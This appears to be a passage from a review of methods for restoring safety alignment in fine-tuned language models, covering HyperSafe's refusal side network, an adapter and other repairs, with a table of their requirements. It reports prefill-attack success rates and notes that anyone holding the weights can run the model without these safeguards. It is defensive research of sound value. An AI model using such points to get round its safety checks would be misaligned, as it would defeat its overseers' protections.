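Fine-tuning on Dolly had raised harmful compliance on AdvBench to between 21% and 26% in three models. The repair reduced it to 1.0% on Llama-3.1-8B, 0.5% on Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.3% on Llama-2-7B, close to the aligned models' 1.4%, 0.0% and 0.0%. (The paper calls this measure a rejection rate, but treats lower values as safer.) The repair raised the evaluation loss by about 0.1, after fine-tuning had lowered it by 0.7 to 2.4. If this loss measures performance on Dolly, as seems likely, the customer keeps most of the benefit of fine-tuning.

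The repair takes roughly an hour and a half on one H100 chip, at about five minutes per epoch. It doesn't fix weaknesses that the aligned model already had. In the recovery test, prefill attacks still succeeded 44.5% of the time, compared with 47.4% on the original model.

### HyperSafe and refusal by a separate network

HyperSafe, the method Aliev and colleagues propose, leaves the fine-tuned weights unchanged. It adds a small side network, about 3% to 4% of the model's size, which uses the model's activations to score each prompt from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). If the score is above 0.5, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise the fine-tuned model answers.

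A second network, called a hypernetwork, produces the side network's weights for each new fine-tuned model. Its input is the model's average activations at every layer on 50 prompts from the customer's field, and it takes under a minute. Most of the work is in preparing the hypernetwork, which is done beforehand for each aligned model. Aliev and colleagues fine-tuned copies of each aligned model on 18 datasets, trained a side network for each copy with about 7,000 harmful prompts, and then trained the hypernetwork to reproduce those side networks.

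On the same twelve datasets, none of which the hypernetwork had seen in training, average harmful compliance fell to 0.1% or less on every test set. Task accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 68.5% on Llama and from 73.0% to 72.8% on Qwen. Side networks made for LoRA models also reduced average harmful compliance in fully fine-tuned versions from 14.6% to 0.1%.

HyperSafe offers some evidence that the activations of compromised models still contain enough information to trigger refusals. Unlike Cao and colleagues' linear probes, its side networks caught nearly all the harmful requests from unfamiliar sources (AdvBench and HEx-PHI). But a side network has 12 layers, so it may compute which requests are harmful instead of just reading a distinction already present in the activations.

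The method is sensitive to its data. With 10 calibration prompts instead of 50, it blocked too many safe prompts, and average accuracy on four tasks fell from 61.6% to 58.7%. When Aliev and colleagues left the instruction datasets out of the hypernetwork's training, harmful compliance rose from 0.05% to 4.88%. The accuracy tests are a poor measure of false refusals because they contain few harmless questions that look harmful.

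### What each repair needs

Seth and colleagues point out that customers often can't use a whole family of repairs because they lack what it requires. Steering and HyperSafe, for example, only work if the customer controls how the model runs. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them.

Repairs described as training-free may still require some training, for example to make RESTA's unaligned copy or SafeMERGE's safe model. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) avoids this training by computing a safety direction from the aligned model and storing it as a small, removable weight change. On eight public models related to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, safety scores averaged 4.9 points below the aligned model's, and the adapter raised them by about 8.5 points with little change in false refusals. On Qwen models, safety gains came with a sharper trade-off against false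 refusals and general ability, so one approach may not suit every model family.

The table lists what each repair needs. "Once" means once for each aligned model, after which the result can serve all its fine-tuned versions.

| Repair | Aligned model | Unaligned counterpart | Prompts | Gradient training | Control of inference | Tuning for each fine-tuned model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
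| Safety vector (RESTA, LSSF) | Yes | Yes | Harmful, with harmful answers; LSSF also uses refusals | Once | No | Strength; for LSSF, also subspace size |
| Averaging with the aligned model | Yes | No | Only to choose the ratio | No | No | Ratio |
| Merging selected layers (SafeMERGE) | Yes | Yes | Harmful, with safe answers | Once | No | Threshold and ratio |
| Removing selected changes (IRR) | Yes | Yes | Harmful, with refusals | Once, plus gradients to rank the weights | No | Share of changes removed |
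| Activation steering (CAST) | Preferably | No | Harmful and harmless | No | Yes | Strength, layer and threshold |
| Refusal direction in the weights (SPECTRA) | Yes | No | Harmful and harmless | No | No | Layer, strength and rank |
| One-shot retraining | Only to select the example | No | One harmful request with a refusal | Ten updates per model | No | Checks for lost task accuracy |
| Retraining on preferences (DPO) | No | No | Hundreds, with better and worse answers | Several epochs per model | No | Dataset and training settings |
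| Completing safety training | Yes | Yes | 330 harmful, 5,000 maths | 18 epochs per model | No | Little; one recipe served three models |
| HyperSafe | To train the hypernetwork | No | Thousands harmful and harmless, plus 50 from the customer's field | Once | Yes | None beyond the 50 prompts |
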